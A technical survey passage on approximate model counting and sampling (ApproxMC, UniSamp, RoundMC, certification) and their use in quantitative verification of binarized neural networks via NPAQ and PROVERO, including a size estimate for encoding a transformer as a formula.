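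For n = 100 and ε = 10%, each fraction must be within 1/8,000 of its true value. By a standard tail bound, about 210 million samples per bit are enough, even if all 100 errors are in the same direction. Independent sampling errors mostly cancel, so 10,000 samples per bit, or a million in total, keep the standard deviation of the final estimate to about 10%. Plain sampling needed over 10^14 runs when p was 2^-40, whereas the million samples would be enough for any p, since the number depends only on n and ε.

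The errors cancel only if the program chooses the branch with one batch of samples and measures its fraction with another. If every split is even and the program uses the same 10,000 samples for both steps, the larger measured fraction is 0.504 on average, and over 100 bits this bias makes the estimated count too low by a factor of about 2.2. Bias in the sampler does not cancel either, so Trevisan runs the sampler with error ε/2n.

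Some functions have a good sampler that needs no oracle. Suppose an input is bad when it matches at least one pattern on a list, where each pattern fixes some of the bits. Counting the bad inputs exactly is #P-complete because the patterns can overlap. To sample a bad input, the sampler chooses a pattern with probability proportional to the number of inputs that match it, fills in the free bits at random, and keeps the result with probability 1/k if it matches k patterns. Fixing a bit leaves another list of patterns, so the same sampler works at every prefix and the reduction gives an efficient approximate count.

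### Exactly uniform sampling

With an NP oracle, the 1986 reduction gives a sampler that is only nearly uniform. Jerrum and colleagues made it exactly uniform with the stronger Σ₂ oracle. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, achieved exact uniformity with an NP oracle by using hashing without counting first.

If there are at most 2n² bad inputs, the algorithm lists them all and picks one at random. Otherwise it looks for a hash function that divides the bad inputs into cells, one for each hash value, with fewer than 2n² in every cell. It tries a random function with few cells, then one with twice as many, and so on. The oracle can check each function because a cell's hash value, together with a list of 2n² bad inputs in that cell, is a certificate that the cell is too large.

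The algorithm then picks a cell at random, lists its bad inputs, and picks a random number j between 1 and 2n². It outputs the j-th bad input on the list, or nothing if the list is shorter than j. Each bad input therefore has the same probability of being output, 1/(number of cells) × 1/(2n²). Picking directly from the list would favour bad inputs in cells that contain few of them.

For example, let n = 128 and suppose there are 2^60 bad inputs. The search ends with high probability at 2^46 cells, which hold 2^14 = 16,384 bad inputs on average, and 2n² is 2^15. Each bad input has probability 2^-46 × 2^-15 = 2^-61, so the algorithm outputs a bad input half of the time. In general, Bellare and colleagues prove that it fails with probability at most 0.8, and we can run it again when it does. An unlucky hash function makes failure more likely but leaves the successful outputs exactly uniform.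 Some chance of failure is unavoidable, because a fixed number of fair coin flips cannot choose evenly among three options.

Pairwise independence is too weak here because it controls the size of only a single cell, and the algorithm needs all 2^46 cells to be about the right size at once. Bellare and colleagues therefore use n-wise independent hash functions, which are polynomials of degree n − 1 over a finite field. These are much harder to compute with than XOR constraints.

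Even an exactly uniform sampler gives only an approximate count, because the reduction estimates each fraction from a finite number of samples. If the sampler gave an exact count, Toda's theorem would imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### UniSamp

Delannoy and Meel's sampler, UniSamp, returns to XOR constraints and examines only one cell. For a tolerance ε of 0.3, it first estimates the number of bad inputs to within a factor of √2, then adds enough XOR constraints to leave about 200 bad inputs. It lists those that remain and stops if there are more than 802. Otherwise it picks a number from 1 to 802 and outputs the bad input at that position in the list, if there is one.

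The output is not exactly uniform, because a bad input cannot be selected when its cell overflows. If the initial count is accurate, the overflow has probability at most 1/400. In the proof, we fix one input in the cell and then treat the others as pairwise independent, so the hash values of any three inputs must be independent. Random XOR constraints have this property.

UniSamp calls the counter once, and the counter needs only constant accuracy and a failure probability of at most ε/4. For a fixed ε, UniSamp makes order log n calls to a SAT oracle. This is an idealised SAT solver that returns a solution in one step whenever one exists. An NP oracle needs about n queries to find a solution, so Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of NP calls at order n log n. Delannoy and Meel's own bound is order n NP calls, because only the listing step needs solutions. The 1986 sampler makes order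 n² log n calls with either kind of oracle.

Delannoy and Meel ran all three samplers with a real SAT solver on 562 formulas from applications such as circuit analysis and program synthesis, with a limit of one hour:

| Sampler | Output | SAT-oracle calls for fixed ε | Independence of hash values | Timeouts out of 562 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerrum and colleagues | nearly uniform | n² log n | pairs | 544 |
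| Bellare and colleagues | exactly uniform | n² log n | n at a time | 562 |
| Delannoy and Meel | nearly uniform | log n | triples | 0 |

The number of variables was a poor guide to UniSamp's running time. A formula with 188,361 variables took 315 seconds per sample, while one with 4,185 variables took 3,349 seconds.

### The ideal distribution for importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that favours bad inputs, then reweights them to recover the original probability. If r is a string of n fair coin flips, the estimate of p is the average of

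f(r) × 2^-n / q(r), with r drawn from q.

This average has the right expected value as long as q gives every bad input some probability. Its variance depends on how much the weights vary. If q is uniform on the bad inputs, then q(r) = 1/#f for each bad input r, so every weight is #f/2^n = p and a single draw gives the exact answer. A perfect uniform sampler of bad inputs therefore provides the ideal proposal distribution.

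But the weight contains q(r), which is 1/#f for this ideal distribution, and #f is unknown. The reduction from sampling to counting finds q(r) for one bad input by measuring one conditional probability at a time and multiplying the results. In the example, q(1111) = 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so p = (1/16)/(1/3) = 3/16. For prompts from a language model, Bayes' rule likewise gives p as the model's probability of one particular bad prompt divided by that prompt's probability among bad prompts.

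A sampler that chooses each bit or token with an explicit probability provides q(r) directly, and it need not be very close to ideal. If it draws only bad inputs, each with a probability within a factor of 2 of the ideal, then 50 draws reduce the estimate's relative standard deviation to at most 10%.

Missing some bad inputs is more serious. Suppose q is uniform on 1011 and 1111 and never produces 0111. Every weight is (1/16)/(1/2) = 1/8, so the estimate is 1/8 instead of 3/16, and the error can't be detected from the weights because they are all equal.

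### Why a supply of bad inputs may not be enough

The reduction needs a sampler that works under every prefix it fixes. If it only has samples from the full set, few of them will match the prefix after a small number of bits. For example, if there are 2^60 bad inputs and each bit splits them evenly, only about one of a million samples matches a 20-bit prefix, although 2^40 bad inputs still share it.

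In general, using the samples more cleverly does not avoid this. *Quantum Lower Bounds for Approximate Counting via Laurent Polynomials* (Aaronson, Kothari and colleagues, 2019) considers a classical algorithm that can draw uniform samples from a subset S of N items and test whether any item belongs to S. To tell whether S has w members or 2w, the algorithm needs either about √w samples or about N/w tests. Until a member is drawn twice, samples from a random set of size w look the same as samples from one twice as large. With 2^60 bad inputs among 2^100 strings, the algorithm needs on the order of 2^30 samples or 2^40 tests.

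This bound applies to algorithms that treat S as a black box. A sampler that works for every program f also works for f₀ and f₁, so it meets the condition of the reduction, but a sampler built for one particular function may not. Suppose f returns 1 whenever the first bit is 0, and otherwise returns 1 only if the remaining bits satisfy some hard formula. At least half of all strings are bad, so drawing random strings until one is bad gives exactly uniform samples. But sampling the bad inputs that begin with 1 is as hard as solving the formula.

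Finding bad inputs is weaker still, because a search may return any bad input. In the example, the bit-by-bit search with an NP oracle, which tries 0 before 1, returns 0111 every time. For a function with 100 input bits, finding 10,000 different bad inputs proves only that p is at least 8 × 10^-27, even if the true value is 2^-40, or about 9 × 10^-13.

Sampling solutions nearly uniformly can also be computationally harder than finding one. For formulas with two variables per clause, finding a solution is easy but approximate counting is NP-hard, and Trevisan notes that the reduction from counting to sampling makes nearly uniform sampling hard as well. With an NP oracle, finding a solution takes about n queries, while the best method that Chakraborty and colleagues cite for drawing one uniformly at random takes order n² log n.

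## ApproxMC: a SAT solver as the oracle

ApproxMC uses Stockmeyer's method to estimate the number of satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula, with a SAT solver in place of the NP oracle. Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi introduced it in 2013, thirty years after Stockmeyer's theorem.

### Why the theorem had no implementation

For two decades, no solver was good enough to take the oracle's place. Meel (2017), in *Constrained Counting and Sampling*, recalls that solvers handled at most a few hundred variables twenty years earlier but could handle millions by 2017. Most of the gain came from conflict-driven clause learning. Such a solver guesses the value of a variable, works out which other values follow, and continues until some clause fails. It then derives a new clause that records which guesses caused the failure. This clause keeps the solver from trying the same combination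 again and, if it is short, can rule out a huge part of the search space.

Better solvers alone were not enough, because Stockmeyer's algorithm joins many copies of the formula to get an accurate estimate. Meel notes that each query then involves on the order of n/ε variables. The hashing-based counters of the 2000s avoided these larger queries but gave only upper or lower bounds, with no guarantee that the bounds were tight. Other counters extrapolated from samples, and their estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. ApproxMC counts the solutions in larger cells instead of copying the formula. This keeps the accuracy guarantee, and every query has only the original n variables.

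### How ApproxMC makes one estimate

1. Compute a threshold from the tolerance: 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1+ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)². For ε = 0.8 this is about 72.
2. Use the solver to list solutions of the formula. After each solution, add a clause that excludes it and run the solver again. If the solutions run out before the threshold, return their exact number.
3. Otherwise draw a sequence of random XOR constraints and find the smallest m for which the first m constraints leave a cell below the threshold.
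4. List the solutions in that cell and multiply their number by 2^m.

The function in the earlier example has 100 input bits and 2^60 bad inputs. The expected number of survivors is 128 with 53 constraints and 64 with 54, so the search usually stops at m = 54. If the cell then contains 61 bad inputs, the estimate is 61 × 2^54, about 5% below the true count.

The 2013 version tried m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with fresh constraints each time. In the example, it would examine 54 cells and call the solver about 3,900 times for one estimate. ApproxMC2, which Meel describes in detail, draws the whole sequence of constraints once and adds them in order. Each cell then lies inside the one before it, so once a cell is below the threshold, all later ones are too. The program can double m until the cell is small enough, then bisect. In the example, this means examining 12 cells, with about 740 solver calls.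 Later repetitions start at the previous value of m and usually need only two or three cells. Meel measured a speedup of one to two orders of magnitude over the first version.

The threshold rises quickly as ε shrinks. A guaranteed error of 10% requires cells of up to about 1,300 solutions, and an error of 1% requires about 101,000.

### The median, and what rounding adds

A single estimate can be wrong if a cell near the crossing is unusually small or large. For the example, the analysis needs to consider only four cells. The probabilities are upper bounds that hold for any formula at ε = 0.8:

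| XOR constraints | Expected solutions | Harmful event | Probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 256 | 72 or fewer | 0.016 |
| 53 | 128 | 71 or fewer | 0.048 |
| 54 | 64 | 35 or fewer | 0.092 |
| 55 | 32 | 17 or fewer, or 47 or more | 0.203 |

The bounds on the failure probability of a single estimate add up to 0.36. ApproxMC reduces this probability by making several independent estimates and returning their median, which is wrong only if at least half of them are wrong. Nine estimates bring the median's failure probability δ down to 0.2. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) reports that δ = 0.1 takes 21 estimates and δ = 0.001 takes 117.

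Yang and Meel noticed that this calculation is too pessimistic. The median is too low only if more than half of the estimates are too low, and too high only if more than half are too high, so errors in opposite directions do not combine to make the median wrong. They also changed the algorithm to make low estimates rarer. At ε = 0.8, their counter RoundMC replaces any cell count below about 35 with 35. Suppose the search in the example reaches 55 constraints and finds only 15 solutions. The old estimate would be less than half the true count, while the rounded one would be 10% above it. Rounding eliminates the low estimates in the last row of the table. The remaining bounds are 0.157 for an estimate that is too low and 0.169 for one that is too high.

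Three repetitions are now enough for δ = 0.2, five for δ = 0.1 and 19 for δ = 0.001. Each repetition makes the same solver calls as before, so the running time falls almost in proportion to the number of repetitions. With δ = 0.001 and a limit of 5,000 seconds, RoundMC finished 1,202 of 1,890 formulas and ApproxMC4 finished 998. On the formulas that both finished, RoundMC was 4.7 times faster on average.

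### What ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 guarantee

Most published experiments use ε = 0.8, often with δ = 0.2. With these settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. For example, if p is 2^-40, or about 9.1 × 10^-13, the estimate falls between 5.1 × 10^-13 and 1.6 × 10^-12 at least 80% of the time. The probability comes only from the random constraints, so the guarantee holds for every formula, even one chosen by an adversary.

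Actual errors are much smaller. Yang and Meel compared RoundMC with an exact counter and found an average error of 10%. The guarantee is loose because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for the worst possible distribution of cell sizes. In the example, a cell with 64 expected solutions has a standard deviation of at most 8, or 12.5%, and taking the median reduces the error further.

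### Why a solver's solutions do not save calls

For fixed ε and δ, ApproxMC makes on the order of log n solver calls, and a lower bound that Chakraborty and colleagues proved in 2023 leaves little room for improvement. Stockmeyer's lower bound covered only oracles that give yes-or-no answers, but the 2023 bound holds even for an oracle that returns a uniformly random solution of any formula, including exponentially long ones.

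Their proof uses a family of roughly n^(3/4) formulas, each with about half as many solutions as the one before, so an accurate count reveals which formula the algorithm received. Shuffling the 2^n inputs does not change a formula's count, so the only useful information in a returned solution is which of the earlier query sets contain it. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this membership pattern provides too little information to identify the formula in fewer calls. They complete the proof with Fano's inequality, which relates missing information to the probability of error.

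The number of calls is already modest, at about 1,900 for nine repetitions in the example. But neither Stockmeyer's theorem nor the lower bound limits how long a call takes, and the count fails if the solver never finishes one.

### Why XOR constraints are hard

A random XOR constraint on 100 bits contains about 50 of them. Writing a 50-bit XOR directly would take 2^49 clauses, one for each assignment with the wrong parity, so programs usually split it into short XORs joined by extra variables.

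Splitting keeps the formula small but does not make the search easy. An ordinary clause can force a value after a few guesses, if they make all but one of its terms false. An XOR of 50 variables forces nothing until 49 of them have values, and changing any one of them reverses the result. The solver can therefore make dozens of guesses before it reaches a conflict, and the clause it learns may exclude only one narrow combination of values. For some contradictory sets of parity constraints, any proof of the contradiction that uses only the reasoning steps behind clause learning has exponential length.

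Gaussian elimination solves the same constraints in polynomial time by repeatedly adding two XORs to get a third in which the shared variables cancel. Thornton (2026), in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*, tested the solver CryptoMiniSat on a contradictory parity formula with 400 clauses. The solver finished in 0.49 seconds with Gaussian elimination and was still running after 120 seconds without it.

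Elimination alone cannot decide a whole ApproxMC query, because the clauses that describe f are not linear equations. But elimination is enough when f is a list of patterns, each fixing some of the input bits. For each pattern, the XOR constraints become linear equations in the free bits, so elimination can list the survivors. Meel shows that ApproxMC2 then runs in polynomial time without an oracle.

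### Three remedies

One remedy is to build elimination into the solver. CryptoMiniSat combines elimination with clause learning, and the third and fourth versions of ApproxMC mainly improved how the two work together. Because the constraints stay the same, the guarantee still holds.

Arithmetic constraints have done much worse than XORs. Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, compared the two in pact, a counter for formulas that combine fixed-width integers with other data such as real or floating-point numbers. An arithmetic constraint fixes a weighted sum of the integers, for instance modulo a prime. One such constraint can split the solutions into many cells, so pact needs fewer of them, but the solver has to handle multiplication. Pact finished 456 formulas with XORs, and 33 and 40 with two kinds of arithmetic constraints.

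Another remedy is to put fewer variables in each XOR. This can weaken the guarantee, because similar solutions then tend to survive or disappear together. If each constraint includes each of the 100 bits with probability 5% instead of 50%, two solutions that differ in one bit satisfy or violate a constraint together 95% of the time. When one of them survives 54 constraints, the other also survives with probability 6%, compared with 2^-54 when bits are included with probability 50%. The average cell size is still correct, but tightly clustered solutions can produce very uneven cells. Earlier programs with sparse constraints gave up the guarantee in practice.

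Meel and Akshay (2020), in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, found a way to keep it. Their counter, ApproxMC5, starts with dense constraints and makes later ones sparser, so that the i-th includes each variable with probability of order (log i)/i. They proved that cell sizes vary most when the solutions are packed as closely as possible, which let them bound the variance for every set. The constants in the proof were too large to use, so they computed suitable densities numerically. The variance can then be up to 1.1 times the mean, compared with 1 for dense constraints. To compensate, ApproxMC5 raises the threshold by about 10% and must check at the start whether the formula has fewer than about 1,300 solutions.

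The exchange saves time when a formula has so many solutions that counting them takes hundreds of constraints. ApproxMC5 took 72 seconds on a formula with about 2^1761 solutions, which ApproxMC4 could not finish in 5,000 seconds. But on two formulas with about 2^56 solutions, ApproxMC4 finished in roughly an hour and ApproxMC5 ran out of time. A rare output of a function with 100 random bits is closer to the second case.

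The third remedy restricts the XORs to an independent support, a subset of variables whose values determine all the others in every solution. When a program is translated into a formula, its random input bits form such a subset. The translation may add millions of gate variables, but the input bits determine them all, so a function with 100 random bits needs XORs of only about 50 variables, however large the program is. A preprocessor called Arjun looks for still smaller subsets. Shaw and Meel (2026) report in *CSB* that, on 661 formulas about fixed-width integers, Arjun allowed ApproxMC to finish 473 that it could not finish otherwise.

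Distinct solutions differ on an independent support, so the guarantee is unchanged as long as the subset determines the other variables. An error in finding the subset can invalidate the count. When Yang and Meel compared estimates with exact counts, four estimates were slightly above the permitted range, and they traced all four to a bug in Arjun.

Shorter constraints do not always save time. Thornton used parity relations among the solutions to reduce the average constraint from 45 variables to 31, and the median running time fell by only 2%. On the formulas where the relations removed at least a quarter of the variables, the median fell by 10%.

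### Performance on benchmarks

Shaw and Meel's tool csb translates formulas about fixed-width integers into Boolean ones and passes them to an existing counter. Their 661 test formulas come from work on software reliability, cryptographic attacks and similar problems. The table compares its approximate mode, which uses ApproxMC, and two other recent counters with the best earlier approximate counter in each case:

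| Counter | Formulas | Time limit | Finished | Earlier counter | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| csb (2026) | 661 | 3,600 s | 640 | SMTApproxMC | 111 |
| pact (2025) | 3,119 | 3,600 s | 456 | CDM | 83 |
| RoundMC (2023) | 1,890 | 5,000 s | 1,202 | ApproxMC4 | 998 |

SMTApproxMC uses arithmetic constraints, so the first row supports the comparison with pact. Unlike its successor, CDM makes several copies of the formula to reach the desired accuracy, as Stockmeyer's algorithm does.

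The advantage over exact counting depends heavily on the formulas. In its exact mode, csb finished 418 of the 661 formulas, well short of the 640 finished by approximate counting. But when Shaw and Meel counted only the different values that a chosen subset of the variables could take, the exact mode finished 643 and the approximate mode 659. In complexity theory, exact counting is far harder than approximate counting, but the two were almost equally practical on this second task.

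How often pact finishes also depends heavily on the kind of formula. It finished 117 of 129 formulas that combine fixed-width integers with floating-point numbers, but only 284 of 2,713 that combine fixed-width integers with arrays.

Hashing counters usually fail by running out of time. In November 2026 Thornton ran his own counter, with CryptoMiniSat as the solver, on 74 formulas from ApproxMC's benchmark set. He made nine estimates per formula with ordinary random constraints. On 63 formulas, every estimate finished within the 30-second limit. The median time for these estimates was 0.1 seconds, and the average number of solver calls was 188. Only 0.5% of the estimates were off by more than a factor of 1.8, although the theoretical bound is 36%. On each of the other 11 formulas, at least one estimate exceeded the time limit. The search needs few cells on any formula, so a slowdown of more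 than 300 times suggests that individual solver calls took longer.

### How the choice of formulas flatters the results

These percentages do not estimate how often a counter would succeed on a new problem. For pact, Shaw and Meel removed all formulas that had fewer than 500 solutions or for which the solver CVC5 found no solution within five seconds. A rare output may have fewer than 500 bad inputs, or its first bad input may take hours to find, and the filter excludes both cases.

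Even among the formulas that passed, pact failed on 85%, so finding one solution quickly is far from enough. At five seconds per call, an hour allows 720 calls, which would fill only about ten cells. Solvers save time by keeping learned clauses between calls, but the XOR constraints can make each call harder than the original search.

Other benchmark sets are biased in the opposite direction. Yang and Meel assembled their 1,890 formulas because ApproxMC4 with Arjun could finish almost all of an older set of 1,896. The same program finished only 53% of the new set.

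Accuracy tests are even more selective, since they require a known exact count. For pact, Shaw and Meel obtained exact counts by listing all the solutions, which succeeded on only nine of the benchmark formulas. They added formulas with 100 to 500 solutions to bring the total to 64. The average error was 3% and the largest was 26%. They had no exact counts to compare with for the formulas with the most solutions, where pact's count depends most on hashing.

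### Certifying a count

An estimate from ApproxMC depends on the solutions the solver returns and on its reports that no more exist. Anyone can check a solution by substituting its values into the formula, but a report that no more exist needs a proof. Many solvers can record the clauses they learn, and a much simpler program can then verify that each one follows from the formula and the earlier clauses. Gaussian elimination complicates this because adding two long XORs may take a very large number of clause steps. A practical proof format must therefore allow XOR steps directly.

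To certify one estimate at ε = 0.8, a counter can supply 73 solutions that satisfy the first m − 1 constraints, all the solutions that satisfy the first m, and a proof that this second list is complete. This shows that the search stopped in the right place and that the final cell count is correct, but not that the constraints were random. The checker, rather than the counter, should supply the random bits, because otherwise someone could try many sets of constraints and submit the one with the most convenient result.

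In 2024 Yong Kiam Tan, Jiong Yang, Mate Soos, Magnus Myreen and Kuldeep Meel built a system of this kind for ApproxMC. They proved the algorithm's (ε, δ) guarantee once in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks every step mechanically. They combined this proof with certificates for the solver calls in each run, so users do not have to trust the counter or the solver.

A certified estimate still has a failure probability of δ. The same year, Meel, Chakraborty and S. Akshay studied auditable counters, whose certificates prove that the estimate is accurate without relying on chance. The counting algorithms and their auditors use oracles for the second or third level of the polynomial hierarchy, so an ordinary SAT solver cannot directly replace these oracles.

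Certificates for the counter also don't show whether the formula correctly describes the original program. In csb, Shaw and Meel compared the circuit for each integer operation with its standard textbook construction and tested it on all 3-bit inputs. They also disabled simplifications that preserve the existence of a solution but might change the number of solutions. They left a fully mechanical proof of the translation to future work.

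## NPAQ: counting bad inputs of binarized networks

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool that is the most direct use of Stockmeyer's theorem on neural networks. NPAQ translates a trained network and a property of its inputs and outputs into a Boolean formula. ApproxMC then estimates how many inputs have the property, so the estimate has ApproxMC's (ε, δ) guarantee.

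NPAQ handles only binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. These networks need little memory and run fast, so engineers use them on small devices. Binarized networks also suit SAT solvers, because each neuron is a simple condition on bits.

### From a neuron to a threshold

A binarized neuron multiplies each input by +1 or −1 and adds up the results. It then adds a bias, rescales the sum with constants learned in training, and outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise. The constants are real numbers, but they only move the threshold. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, a neuron has three inputs with weight +1 and outputs +1 when

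0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0,

which simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Three values of ±1 can add up only to −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two inputs are +1. If we write +1 as true and −1 as false, this is a cardinality constraint, a condition that at least k bits on a list are true. An input with weight −1 goes on the list negated. The last layer compares the scores of the classes in pairs, and each comparison is also a cardinality constraint. No real-number arithmetic remains.

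Baluta and colleagues also convert formulas into networks. A neuron with k = 1 computes "or", and a neuron whose k equals its number of inputs computes "and", so a binarized network can compute any given Boolean formula with one neuron for each clause and one for the output. Exact counting is therefore #P-hard even for binarized networks, and estimation is NP-hard.

### Clauses that preserve the count

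NPAQ turns a cardinality constraint into clauses with a sorting circuit that moves the true bits to the front. The k-th sorted bit is true exactly when at least k of the input bits are true. The circuit consists of comparators. Each comparator takes two bits and outputs y₁, which is true if at least one of them is true, and y₂, which is true if both are.

A single comparator with outputs y₁ and y₂ can encode the constraint x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 if y₂ is required to be true. To save clauses, the encoding includes only the implications from outputs to inputs: if y₂ is true then both inputs are true, and if y₁ is true then at least one input is. Requiring y₂ forces x₁ and x₃ to be true but leaves y₁ free, so the formula has two satisfying assignments while the constraint has one.

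The extra assignment is harmless when searching for a solution, but in a count every free variable doubles the result, and twenty of them multiply it by about a million. Dividing the count by a fixed factor does not correct this, because the number of free variables can differ between inputs. The standard translation of programs into formulas avoids the problem by making the input determine every gate variable, but it needs more clauses.

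NPAQ instead counts the different settings of the input bits. Baluta and colleagues call an encoding equi-witnessable if it meets two conditions:

- Every solution of the original problem extends to at least one satisfying assignment of the formula.
- Every satisfying assignment of the formula, restricted to the original variables, is a solution of the original problem.

The number of different restricted assignments then equals the original count. In the example, the two assignments agree on x₁ and x₃, so they count as one. ApproxMC can count this way directly by treating solutions with the same input bits as one.

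Joining two such encodings with "and" preserves both conditions as long as they share only original variables, so NPAQ can translate a network one neuron at a time. But a hidden neuron needs implications in both directions. If its variable could be false while enough of its inputs were true, the formula would have solutions that do not match any run of the network. Some harmless inputs would then count as bad, and restricting the count to the input bits would not remove them.

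### The experiment

Baluta and colleagues trained networks with one to three hidden layers on two datasets: black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 10 pixels by 10, and census records with 66 binary features. Snapshots at different stages of training gave them 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. They wrote 1,056 formulas for three studies:

| Study | Formulas | Possible inputs | Fraction with the property | Timeouts |
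|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 960 | up to 75 million | 9% to 39% (averages over images) | 26 |
| Trojans | 60 | 2^96 | 0.15% to 70% | 5 |
| Fairness | 36 | up to 2^66 | 2% to 89%, and one entry of 0.00% | 0 |

The robustness formulas describe misclassified images that differ from a given image in a few pixels. In the trojan study, an attacker has trained the network to output a chosen class whenever a small trigger pattern appears, and the count is the number of images with the trigger that the network assigns to that class. The fairness study counts the census records for which changing only marital status, gender or race changes the predicted income.

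With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, NPAQ solved 1,025 of the formulas (97.1%), each within 24 hours on one processor core. The largest formulas had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, but translating a network never took more than about a minute. Of the 31 timeouts, 27 came from the deepest network, which has three hidden layers. When five pixels could change, NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 images for this network.

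When Baluta and colleagues reduced ε from 0.8 to 0.1 on three formulas, counting took about 16 times as long. This is close to the slowdown expected from the algorithm, since ApproxMC's cells can then hold up to about 1,300 solutions instead of 72, or 18 times as many. The smaller ε made little difference to the estimates, which changed by at most about 10%.

### How rare the outputs were

NPAQ's guarantee holds for any probability, but almost everything that Baluta and colleagues measured was common enough to sample.

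In the robustness study, the four ordinary networks misclassified between 10% and 39% of the altered images on average. Estimating a probability with a relative standard deviation of 10% takes about 900 random samples when the probability is 10%, and about 160 when it is 39%. The exact count can also be found without sampling, because there are only about 75 million ways to change exactly five of 100 pixels. A program that evaluated 10,000 images a second could try them all in about two hours, less than a tenth of the time NPAQ ran on each of the 17 images before it stopped without a result.

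Some images have very few bad inputs or none, which the averages don't show. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, reran the 960 robustness formulas and found that 125 have no satisfying assignment. For these formulas, complete search proves that p is zero without trying every input, which sampling can't do.

The rarest event with a reported nonzero probability is in the trojan study, where one network assigned the attacker's chosen class to 0.15% of the images with the trigger, or about 10^26 of the 2^96 possible images. Testing them all is infeasible, but about 67,000 random samples would estimate the proportion with a relative error of about 10%, in seven seconds at the same speed.

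The same network gave the chosen class for 36% of the test images with the trigger. The two figures differ because almost all of the 2^96 images are random noise, while the test images show handwritten digits. NPAQ weights all pixel settings equally, so its answer is a probability under the uniform distribution. To estimate p for realistic images, the formula would also have to include a generator of such images.

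Only the 0.00% in the fairness study may be a truly rare output. In one network, changing marital status from married to divorced never or almost never moved the predicted income in one of the two directions. The published figure has two decimal places, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to 0.005%.

NPAQ's solving time did not depend much on the fraction of inputs with the property, which is encouraging and agrees with the theory. But the nonzero fractions reported span less than three orders of magnitude, so the experiment does not show how long NPAQ would take for a fraction of 10^-12.

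### Checking and speeding up the counts

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) counts exactly, using decision diagrams in place of a SAT solver. A decision diagram is a graph that reads the input bits one at a time and merges prefixes that leave the same possibilities open. For a cardinality constraint, the graph only has to track how many bits have been true so far, so it stays small. Once the diagram for a whole network is built, counting its solutions takes time proportional to the diagram's size.

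On small regions, this method ran 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ. For a network with 784 input pixels, changing up to six of them gives about 3 × 10^14 images, and the exact count took four minutes on average. But the diagrams can grow quickly. When Zhang and colleagues allowed every possible input, a network with 36 input bits took three hours, and one with 64 did not finish within the time limit.

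Compared with the exact counts, 89 of NPAQ's 115 estimates were within the guaranteed factor of 1.8, while 19 were too high and 7 too low. That is 77% instead of at least 80%, a shortfall small enough to be chance. But ApproxMC usually does much better than its guarantee, so a mismatch between the two encodings or a bug in one of the tools seems more likely than bad luck. The exact figures also look inconsistent. For one network, the average misclassified fraction rises from 26% to 97% when a fourth pixel may change, yet Zhang and colleagues report that it is 3% or less for at least two of the ten images.

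Yang and colleagues kept ApproxMC but removed most of the clauses. Their solver stores each neuron as a cardinality constraint and tracks how many of its inputs are true and how many are undecided. For the neuron that needs two true inputs out of three, the solver turns it on as soon as two are true and off as soon as two are false. If the neuron has to be on and one input is false, the other two must be true. This method needs no sorting circuit or auxiliary variables.

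The new counter finished 868 of the 960 robustness formulas within the 5,000-second limit, compared with 770 for ApproxMC on clauses and 424 for an exact counter. The gain was much larger for certified counts. Yang and colleagues produced and checked certificates for 827 formulas, while the earlier certified version of ApproxMC managed 41, because its certificates had to record the value of every auxiliary variable. For each of the 960 formulas, including the 92 that the counter did not finish, the new solver could also decide within 75 seconds whether any bad input exists.

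### PROVERO: giving up the formula

Three members of the NPAQ team used a different method to handle larger networks. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) describe PROVERO, which treats the network as a black box and runs it on random inputs. It uses no formula or solver, so it works for any architecture and any distribution that a program can sample from.

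With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO outputs yes if p is at most a threshold θ and no if p is above θ + η. Either answer is acceptable in between. It first tries tests that need few samples and can settle the question when p is far from θ. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.3, it needs 4,246 samples, while estimating p to the same precision without these tests takes 55 million.

This let PROVERO handle image classifiers with up to 50 million hidden units. On three of the large networks, it used 645,000 to 745,000 samples per image. NPAQ could not run on any of the 38 networks in the study.

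In exchange, PROVERO gives no guarantee on relative error. Its experiments used η between 0.001 and 0.01, which is too coarse to distinguish probabilities of 10^-12, 10^-15 and zero. Setting θ = 0 and η = 10^-12 would distinguish 10^-12 from zero, but by PROVERO's formula a single test would take about 9 × 10^12 samples. The number of samples again grows with 1/p.

### The size of a formula for a transformer

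NPAQ's encoding grows linearly with the network, so one can estimate how large the formula would be for a language model. Consider a transformer with a billion parameters that reads a prompt of 100 tokens, and assume the following:

- Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token.
- Weights and activations have 8 bits and sums have 32, so the two operations together take about 500 logic gates.
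- Each gate adds one variable and up to four clauses.

One token then needs 10^9 × 500 = 5 × 10^11 variables. The weights are the same for every token but the activations are not, so each token needs its own copy of the circuit. The whole prompt takes about 5 × 10^13 variables and up to 2 × 10^14 clauses. That is 14 million times as many variables as NPAQ's largest formula has, and at 24 bytes per clause the formula would fill almost five petabytes.

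The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Many gates would simplify because the weights are fixed, but 16-bit floating-point arithmetic would need several times more gates. The transformer's other operations, such as the products between tokens in its attention layers, add little for a prompt this short. Each additional output token would add another copy of the circuit.

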